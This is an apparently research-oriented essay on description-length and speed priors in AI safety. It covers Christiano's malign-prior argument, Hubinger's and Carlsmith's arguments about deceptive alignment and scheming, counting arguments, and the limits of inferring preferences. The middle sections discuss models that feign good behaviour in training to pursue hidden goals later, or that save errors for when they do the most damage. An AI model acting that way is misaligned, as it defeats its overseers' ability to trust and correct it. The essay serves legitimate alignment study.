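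One reply is that influencing a system usually takes much less computation than running it. If a government consults ten experts, one of them can guess which signs of competence it will look for without simulating the government or the other nine. Another commenter pointed out that the other experts can make the same guesses, so each has to reason about all the others. Influence is still possible, since some people are better at such contests than others, but the agents need an advantage, and Christiano's argument does not establish that they have one.

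### Is the limit singular?

People who discuss the argument often treat the approximation as exact, hoping that a good approximation behaves almost like the ideal. Nostalgebraist objects that this is probably a singular limit, where even a very close approximation can behave very differently from the ideal. He compares it to air flowing past a wing. A theory that sets the air's viscosity to zero leaves out the thin layer of slow air at the wing's surface, so it gets the forces on the wing badly wrong, however small the real viscosity is.

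In the exact case, the prior inside the simulated world is the same as the prior outside it, so analysing one level is enough. With approximations, the inner prior is a cruder version of the outer one and contains a still cruder version, and so on, so the top level's behaviour depends on the whole series.

Suppose each level introduces an error of 1%. If every error passes up to the top undiminished, the errors from a hundred levels can add up to 100%, and the idealised analysis is worthless. If each error halves with every level it passes through, the total never exceeds 2%, and the idealised analysis is nearly right. The hostile-prior argument works only if something like the second case holds. Nostalgebraist doesn't prove that the first case holds, and says he hasn't worked out how the series behaves.

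He also doubts that the errors can be made small. As with Kolmogorov complexity, a program can get ever closer to the universal prior but can't compute the remaining error.

The main reply in the same discussion draws on chess. A chess program has to consider what its opponent will do, which depends on what the opponent expects the program to do, and so on, further than it can calculate. Some programs play out the later moves at random, and this crude model of the deeper levels is often good enough to find a strong move. The commenter took this as a reason to begin by assuming a regular limit, but agreed that it wasn't a proof. Chess is also a favourable example, because every game ends and the rules determine who has won. Simulated agents have no comparable way to check whether their model of a distant predictor is any good.

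The same commenter noted that the argument doesn't need the exact prior. A prior over a finite set of programs that all halt would be computable and could still include universes with clever agents. This would solve the problem of uncomputability but not the loop, because agents in one of those universes would still have to model a predictor that runs their own program.

### Reflective oracles

Theorists have a way to make this kind of self-reference consistent. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an imaginary device O that takes a machine M and a probability p and reports whether M returns 1 with a probability above p. The machine M may itself consult O. The conditions are

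- if P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1;
- if P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0.

If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random. Consider a machine that queries O on whether the machine itself will return 1 with a probability above ½, and then returns the opposite of O's answer. No fixed answer can be right. But if O answers 1 with probability ½, the machine also returns 1 with probability exactly ½, so both answers are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the conditions for all such machines at once.

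*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses such an oracle to build a counterpart to the universal prior. This counterpart weights each machine T by 2^(−K(T)), as Solomonoff's prior does, but its machines can consult the oracle. Agents inside a machine can then reason about predictors of the same kind as the one outside, which removes the mismatch between the exact prior and a computable approximation.

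It is less clear that the agents could send a useful message. If they look up what the predictor will read from their world and then do something else, the only consistent solution may be random noise, as with the machine that contradicts its own forecast. If they go along with the forecast instead, there may be many consistent solutions, and the theory doesn't determine which one occurs. Another participant replied that noise is not inevitable, because if agents have 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions and only two are consistent, the oracle has narrowed the choice by 99 bits. Both outcomes are possible, and nobody in the discussion provided the model of the situation needed to tell which one applies.

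Reflective oracles also don't address computing time. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of a version of AIXI built on them, partly because a program can approach the answers of one such oracle step by step, but they consider the model's assumption of unlimited computation a serious limitation. *Embedded Agency* likewise says that the oracles avoid paradox by randomising, but that the agents built on them have several major limitations. The oracles resolve the objection that the exact case is inconsistent, but they don't show that a finite predictor would behave like the exact one.

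### A version that doesn't need the universal prior

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thinks it is a mistake to blame the strangeness of Solomonoff's prior. In a review of Mark Xu's post she argues that the danger requires only three things:

- The AI system prefers simple explanations.
- Its hypotheses are about its own observations and actions, as if it stood outside the world. She calls this "cartesianism".
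- It can reason well enough to work out which kinds of simple universe produce civilisations, and what those civilisations tend to want.

She illustrates this with a story about a highly intelligent being that wizards summon to save their world. The being soon understands the laws of that world but can't explain why it sees through its own eyes rather than those of a milkmaid or a wizard. A theory that describes only the world needs extra bits to specify the viewpoint. If simulators had created the world to influence this being, they would have put its viewpoint somewhere easy to specify. The being concludes that it is probably in a simulation and sets out to please the simulators.

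The being in the story estimates general facts about other universes rather than simulating them in detail, much as a biologist can say something about life on other planets without simulating one. Nostalgebraist's objection about slow copies therefore has less force here. David Matolcsi (2024) also argues that the part about Solomonoff induction is not essential and that a more general argument can replace it.

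Kosoy's version does not assume unlimited computation, but it relies heavily on the third condition. It is unclear whether anyone could learn enough about the values of unknown civilisations to act on them. They may also want incompatible things, in which case their influence could cancel out. One commenter doubted that such abstract reasoning would override more immediate motives, since no theory about other universes would persuade him to stab his family. He suggested that an AI system could stop and ask whenever its motives conflicted. Kosoy replied that a system that stopped for every small conflict would never do anything, and that if it tolerated some conflict, the hostile hypotheses would win because they explain so many bits that the true one does not.

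Cole Wyeth had long rejected Christiano's argument because he thought a sound method of prediction should give every possibility its proper weight, including the possibility that we are in a simulation. He partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), because any real predictor is a physical part of the universe it predicts, and Solomonoff induction ignores this. The camera's viewpoint therefore looks more surprising than it should, and a theory that explains it by interested simulators gets undeserved credit.

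Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. A hostile universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early, have enormous computing power and contain agents who care a great deal about influencing other universes. These agents might also have to coordinate with rivals in other universes. Every important decision that passes without interference is evidence against their existence, though that evidence may come too late for anyone who faces an irreversible decision early on.

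### Charging for time

The speed prior lowers the weight of programs that run for a long time. The main reason to hope this might solve the problem, given by Mark Xu, is that agents who have to evolve, learn physics and simulate other universes before they make any useful prediction would be at a disadvantage against faster programs.

The size of this disadvantage depends on the penalty. Suppose a simulation of a hostile universe takes 10¹²⁰ steps. If a prior divides each program's weight by its running time, the penalty is equivalent to making the program about 400 bits longer, which is only 50 bytes. An honest program that simulates our universe from the beginning would get a similar penalty. If the hostile program took a million times as long, because it had to simulate our universe inside another one, its penalty would be just 20 bits larger. Xu guesses that the agents save 30 to 40 bits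 by choosing important targets, so the hostile program could still have more weight than the honest one.

The penalty does more to help rough models that simulate no universe at all. Cohen made this point about BoMAI in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, where he awarded Wei Dai $120 for raising the problem of simulated aliens who predict accurately. He argued that an agent with a speed prior starts out with crude models because it needs evidence before it takes slow ones seriously. But if a rough model loses one more bit than an exact simulation in every thousand predictions, the simulation makes up a 400-bit penalty after 400,000 predictions.

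A fixed limit on running time is stricter, because it excludes every program that simulates a universe in detail. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed a uniform prior over all programs below a certain length and running time, and pointed out that it keeps close equivalents of the usual error guarantees. Another replied that the limit would also exclude the true laws of our universe. The search might then settle on a program that is a clever general predictor, possibly with goals of its own, and that program could save its few permitted errors for when they would do the most damage. The first commenter answered that he only needed a computable predictor that worked well.

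Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, has argued that even the fastest program for a task may contain slow parts. Suppose one program spends 10 seconds searching for a neural network that then takes 5 seconds to solve the problem. Finding a network that takes only 1 second might require a 20-second search. The first program is faster overall, taking 15 seconds instead of 21, even though its network is slower. Xu notes that the network's wasted time could in principle be used to gain influence. The example shows only that a time penalty needn't remove all the wasted time, and a network with time to spare may have no goals at all.

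Kosoy expects speed priors to remain vulnerable because they still favour simple explanations. A participant in the discussion of nostalgebraist's post argued that a hostile program can succeed only if it makes the same predictions with less computation than the predictor that contains it. No program could do this if the predictor were already as efficient as possible. The predictors that people build aren't, so a time penalty alone can't rule out a hostile program.

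### What a formal model would have to show

A formal model could settle parts of this dispute. It would need a predictor with a stated budget of time and memory, and a prior over programs that the predictor can run. Whoever builds the model should choose the universal machine in advance, since a machine designed for the purpose can make either the hostile program or the honest one short. They would then have to compare the total weight of all the programs with hostile agents against that of all the honest ones, including the bits for reading the output, rather than compare one program of each kind.

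To support Christiano's conclusion, the model would have to contain agents that can predict the larger system well enough to influence it within the same budget, and a decision in which a few false predictions do serious harm. Most importantly, it would have to track how the agents' influence changes as the budget grows. If their influence settled at a substantial level, the limit would be regular and the idealised argument would be a fair guide. If it stayed near zero for every finite budget and appeared only when the budget was infinite, nostalgebraist would be right that the limit is singular.

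## Simplicity arguments about goals

Christiano's argument about the universal prior concerned a predictor that weighs every program. Nobody trains neural networks that way, but some researchers use description length to predict which goals an AI system will learn in training. Others have hoped to use it to infer people's goals from their behaviour. In both cases, many combinations of goals and reasoning fit the same behaviour, and researchers disagree about whether the simplest combination is the right one.

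### The shortest goal that passes training

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, calls a model deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. He argues that training will produce such models by default. They behave exactly like aligned models during training, so which kind results depends on the inductive biases of training. In one of his examples, a network learns to distinguish blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, it classifies by colour, although shape would have fitted the training data just as well.

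Hubinger divides a model into knowledge of the world, a method of planning and an objective. He assumes that training is demanding enough for any successful model to understand fully what its trainers want. Knowledge and planning then take about the same number of bits in every successful model, and only the objective differs. It could be

- the trainers' whole goal, written out in full;
- a pointer, meaning an instruction to find out what the trainers want and do it;
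- an unrelated long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, which gives the model a reason to please its trainers until it is free to collect them.

Suppose specifying the whole goal takes 10,000 bits, a reliable pointer to it takes 200, and the goal of collecting gold coins takes 20. If each extra bit halves a model's weight, the coin collector outweighs the model with the pointer by a factor of 2¹⁸⁰. These figures are invented, but Hubinger's argument requires only that the well-meaning models get longer as the trainers' goal becomes more complicated, while the coin collector stays the same length.

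The pointer is the weak spot in this argument. A coin collector must understand the trainers' wishes to pretend to share them, so its knowledge already includes a description of those wishes. A well-meaning model only needs a pointer to that description. If its knowledge consists of 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, then 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them, however complicated. Hubinger replies that a pointer is hard to get right. A duckling finds its mother by a short rule, following the first thing it sees, but the rule fails if a human hatched the egg. A pointer that never fails in training may need many more bits than a crude one.

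He also says that nobody knows how large the difference is. If deceptive models are ahead by 10 bits, a modest change to training might reverse the order. If they are ahead by 10,000, developers may have to rebuild the training process. His separate argument for cases where the result depends on the route training takes doesn't rely on description length.

### What strategy costs

Before answering a question, a deceptive model whose goal is to collect coins has to work out that giving the answer its trainers want now will get it more coins later. A well-meaning model can skip this step. Hubinger accepts that deceptive models are slower, so a penalty on computing time favours well-meaning ones.

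How much a penalty on computation counts against strategic reasoning depends on its form. Levin's Kt adds the logarithm of the running time, so strategic reasoning that increases a model's computation by 5% adds only 0.07 bits, and doubling the computation adds one bit. Even a slightly shorter goal would outweigh that. A penalty proportional to the number of steps could easily reverse the result. An ordinary neural network has neither penalty. It has a fixed number of layers, so reasoning that fits into them is not penalized directly, but it takes up capacity that the network could have used for the task.

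Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) argues that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means and how training selects for it. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning that deception requires matters more than the simpler goals it allows. That is plausible if simpler goals shorten the description by only a few dozen bits, because training constantly pushes a network to use its capacity well. But it remains a judgement, since nobody knows how many steps of computation count as much as one bit of description in real training.

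Hubinger doesn't expect a bias toward fast algorithms to keep us safe, because he thinks developers will move away from it. Larger models do better, and he thinks this is because extra computation lets them use simpler algorithms. He also cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models of different sizes to translate. The smallest models that fitted the training data perfectly had the worst results on new sentences. This is evidence against choosing the smallest network, but it doesn't separate speed from simplicity, because a model with fewer parameters is both quicker to run and shorter to write down.

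A penalty on average computing time might leave a model little time to strategize on easy questions. But on questions that need long reasoning anyway, Hubinger expects that deception could still be the easiest way to reach a good answer.

### Counting schemers

A related argument relies on the number of possible models of each kind rather than on their simplicity. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well. So there are "more" possible schemers, and one might expect training to produce one.

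Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that fit all 992 examples has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions are useless on new problems, but the network still learned to solve them.

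Useless networks, which fit their training data but fail on everything else, are easy to find if one looks for them. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained such networks, which did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training, with the same set of possible networks, produced one that was right 98.5% of the time. So training is very different from a random draw from all the functions that fit.

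Hubinger and others answered that they had always meant to count programs, or settings of a network's parameters, rather than functions. Far more of these implement a simple function than a complex one. Suppose all programs are 20,000 bits long. If the rule for addition takes 1,000 bits, the other 19,000 can be anything, which gives 2¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ programs that add correctly. A program that memorises 992 sums needs about 14,200 bits for its table, which leaves at most 5,800 free. Programs that add therefore outnumber those that memorise by more than 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ to 1. With this way of counting, the argument correctly predicts that networks generalise.

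The answer is sound, but it makes the counting argument depend on the simplicity argument. As a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out, counting programs is equivalent to preferring short ones, because a shorter program leaves more bits free to vary. To conclude that schemers are more numerous, one has to show that they are simpler in whatever sense matters for neural networks, not just that they could have many goals.

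Carlsmith gives a more modest reply. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Learning that he prefers golf to the cinema, even though the city has more cinemas than golf courses, would tell us little about what he ate. Similarly, the fact that networks don't memorise is evidence about scheming only if whatever preference keeps them from memorising also counts against schemers. Carlsmith admits that his argument is "not especially principled", and he would drop it if he had direct evidence about what training favours.

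Belrose and Pope think there is evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when a subtle cue suggests it could get away with misbehaving. They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of strategic reasoning are hard to build. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%. The evidence seems too general for such a low figure. Language models can already change their answers completely when a user inserts the word "not", so the tendency to learn smooth functions doesn't prevent training from producing sharp changes where they are useful.

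The dispute was still going on in 2026, when *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* compared it to a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle, is longer than a side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits in the circle. The answer is ⅓ if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, ½ if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and ¼ if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. "Random" has no definite meaning until we say how the chord is chosen, and the same is true of a random goal.

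One critic replied in the comments that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of sampling goals. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave an example from biology. Of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs repeatedly. The author still gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how developers actually train AI systems. This seems right, because a counting argument is a reason not to assume that good goals will appear by themselves, but we can't use it to work out how probable bad ones are.

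### What networks find simple

Everyone in this debate agrees that networks are more likely to learn some functions than others. Hubinger cites work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who compared ordinary training with repeatedly setting a network's parameters at random and keeping only the networks that fit the data. Both methods produced particular functions with similar probabilities, which suggests that much of this bias comes from the way parameters map to functions rather than from the details of training.

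*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2025) studies networks that give a yes-or-no answer to a short list of yes-or-no inputs. With seven inputs, 128 bits completely specify the function a network computes, and compressing those bits gives an estimate of the function's simplicity. Random parameters produced simple functions far more often than complex ones, and this bias was strong enough to cancel out the vastly greater number of complex functions.

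Nora Belrose had written that she "would be shocked" if the simplicity of neural networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. The 2025 result suggests her claim is too strong, at least for small functions. But a compression method is only a rough stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, because it misses patterns that take substantial computation to find, such as the rule that generates the digits of π.

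Networks miss such patterns too, as Finzi and colleagues found with the cellular automaton rule 30. Its output is very simple by Kolmogorov's measure, but a network with a fixed number of layers can't easily run the rule for 48 updates. Networks' bias towards simplicity therefore includes something like a limit on computing time. What counts as simple for a network also depends on how it receives its data. The rules "go by colour" and "go by shape" are both short in English, and the theory of description length doesn't explain why the network learns the colour rule.

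None of these experiments measures how many bits a goal takes up in a large trained model or how much of the model's computation strategic reasoning would need, and Hubinger's argument depends on both.

### Can the smallest circuit be hostile?

If penalizing computing time makes strategic deception less likely, a strong enough penalty might rule it out. Paul Christiano made this idea precise in *Open question* (2018) by asking whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves some problem could contain what he calls a daemon, a goal-directed reasoner that solves the problem only because doing so serves its own purposes. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates with no loops. Each gate works once per input, so the circuit's size measures the total work it does.

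Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem couldn't contain a daemon. If the daemon has to work out whether to solve the problem, one could replace that reasoning with the answer "yes". The new circuit would be smaller, so the old one wasn't the smallest. The new circuit would also be safe, because it could never decide not to solve the problem.

This argument is hard to turn into a proof. The daemon's reasoning might be mixed up with the useful computation, or scrambled by cryptographic methods. A smaller circuit could then exist even though no efficient procedure could find it by examining the larger one. Christiano thought the answer had little direct importance, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity as well as speed.

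Hubinger argued for the opposite answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He combines many tasks into one, so that the smallest circuit has to search for a suitable model each time. As in his example of the 10-second search, the quickest search may find a slow model, which could use some of the wasted time for strategic reasoning. In Marc Carauleanu's version of the objection, the safety we hoped to get from the time penalty doesn't extend to learning that happens inside the circuit.

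Hubinger's argument assumes that on at least one task, the fastest search finds a deceptive model. It therefore shows that small circuits are no safer than fast training methods, but not how safe those methods are. It also doesn't show that the time penalty caused the problem. A penalty on computation could still make deception less likely without ruling it out.

A simpler counterexample, which involves no search, is the problem of predicting an opponent's moves in a series of games. Any good predictor may have to contain something close to the opponent's reasoning. If the opponent plans to change its play after the training games, the smallest circuit will reproduce that plan. A penalty on size can't exclude the hostile reasoner here, because the problem requires one.

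### Preferences and mistakes

Description length poses a different problem when applied to a human mind. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do, so that an AI system can help them get it. Most of these methods assume that people choose well, apart from random errors. But people also make systematic mistakes, and a method that ignores this will treat the mistakes as preferences.

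In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R measures how much she values each action in each situation. The planner p, which includes all her biases, turns any reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R).

Suppose Ann can have cake or fruit, and takes the cake. She would rather eat fruit, but she gives in whenever cake is in sight. Here are five explanations of what she did.

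| Explanation | How she chooses | Value of cake | Value of fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | Takes what she values most, unless cake is in sight | 0 | 1 |
| Indifferent | Takes the cake whatever she values | 0 | 0 |
| Perfectly rational | Takes what she values most | 1 | 0 |
| Perfectly perverse | Takes what she values least | −1 | 0 |
| The true one reversed | Takes what she values least, unless cake is in sight | 0 | −1 |

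All five explanations predict that Ann takes the cake. Watching her for longer doesn't show which one is right, because each can be extended to cover everything she would do in any situation. The "perfectly rational" Ann, for example, values every action she would take at 1 and all others at 0. An assistant that wants to help Ann should hide the cake if the first explanation is right and serve it if the third is.

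Without further assumptions, the observer can't even guarantee a small loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. If one of two buttons is worth 1 and the other −1, pressing the wrong one loses 2 relative to pressing the right one. An agent that doesn't know which is which can toss a coin, but it still loses 1 on average, half the worst possible loss.

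### Why the shortest explanation doesn't help

The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it fails here, in two steps.

1. Every correct explanation contains the behaviour. Anyone who has p and R can compute π by applying one to the other, which takes only a few extra instructions. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of π.
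2. The indifferent, perfectly rational and perfectly perverse explanations take only a few instructions more than π. "Do π whatever the reward" is one of them, and "value whatever π does, then take what you value most" is another.

In symbols, for some small constant c and any pair (p, R) that fits,

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

The reversed explanation is about as short as the true one, since it adds only two minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

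The constant depends on the programming language, and the proof assumes a language in which these few operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the true explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. A description of Ann's biases has to include how strong each one is and when it applies. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is irrational. This is good evidence that the true explanation is long, but not that it is much longer than π, which has to contain the effects of the same biases.

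One objection is that the shortest description of Ann's behaviour might be her actual goals together with her actual biases, with the degenerate explanations a few instructions longer. Even that small difference would favour the true explanation, but it is unreliable because it depends on the language used. In a language whose basic instruction is "minimise" rather than "maximise", the reversed explanation could be shorter.

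### Charging for time

The degenerate explanations might seem short but slow, because a program has to run π once for every available action to find the one that the perfectly rational Ann values most. With a thousand actions, that takes a thousand times as long as running π once. Kt adds a penalty of only about 10 bits for this, but a penalty proportional to running time could be severe.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that neither kind of penalty works. The indifferent explanation just runs π and ignores the reward, so it takes no longer than the behaviour itself. For the other two, the planner can receive the reward function as code and check whether it has the form "value whatever π does". If so, it runs π once and returns the result. The proof is only a sketch, but the reason behind it is general. Every explanation has to produce Ann's behaviour, so none can use much less time or code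 than that requires, and the degenerate ones come close to the minimum in both.

Other repairs also fail. Limiting the length of the planner alone permits the perfectly rational explanation, whose planner is trivial. Limiting the length of the reward function permits the indifferent explanation. Requiring both to have about the same length excludes all three degenerate explanations but still permits a mixture that treats Ann as indifferent in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the rest.

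So the theorem holds with or without a limit on computation. Its weak point is the assumption that behaviour is the only evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls. She may want to win the money, or she may want to please her opponent Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds better cards. If we could see her brain estimating the odds from the cards, we would have a reason to prefer the first explanation. But we would first have to know which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob.

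People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that an AI system would need some of them too.

### Assuming that people think efficiently

One candidate for such an assumption is that people use their limited mental resources well. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out this approach, resource-rational analysis, in 2020. It resembles Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, with the human brain as the machine. Of all the strategies h that a brain can carry out, it predicts the one that maximises

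E[u(result) − cost(h)],

where u is the value of the result and the cost covers time and mental effort.

Some apparent biases then turn out to be sensible. Suppose someone estimates a quantity by starting from a number she has just heard, which is 12 too high. Each adjustment halves the error but takes effort that she considers as bad as an error of 1. Error plus effort comes to 3 + 2 = 5 after two adjustments, 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 after three, and 0.75 + 4 = 4.75 after four. She should therefore stop after three, with an estimate that is still 1.5 too high. An observer who ignored the effort of thinking would call this a bias toward the starting number.

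The assumption rules out some of the bad explanations of Ann's behavior. A planner that ignores her values wastes any thinking it does, and one that seeks what she values least is worse. But the assumption easily allows the explanation that Ann is perfectly rational. If she values taking the cake for its own sake, then taking it at once, without further thought, is an excellent use of her resources. The assumption might even rule out the true explanation, because giving in to temptation doesn't obviously save any effort. Since the assumption limits only how people reason, it has to be combined with another about what they value, for instance that they care about health and pleasure and not about the act of choosing itself.

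Researchers who use resource-rational analysis usually specify the person's goal themselves, such as making an accurate estimate, and work out the best strategy for it. This can explain mistakes when the goal is known. When it isn't, it is hard to separate how much someone minds spending time and effort from how much she values the result. If she doesn't spend an hour comparing phone contracts to save £30, either the hour is worth more than £30 to her or she doesn't care much about money. Observing her other choices between time and money would help, provided she values both consistently.

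Armstrong and Mindermann had considered earlier versions of the idea and thought them extremely difficult to apply in practice. One version explains biases as efficient in the environment where humans evolved. Inferring values this way requires assuming that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, but people who use contraception are a common counterexample.
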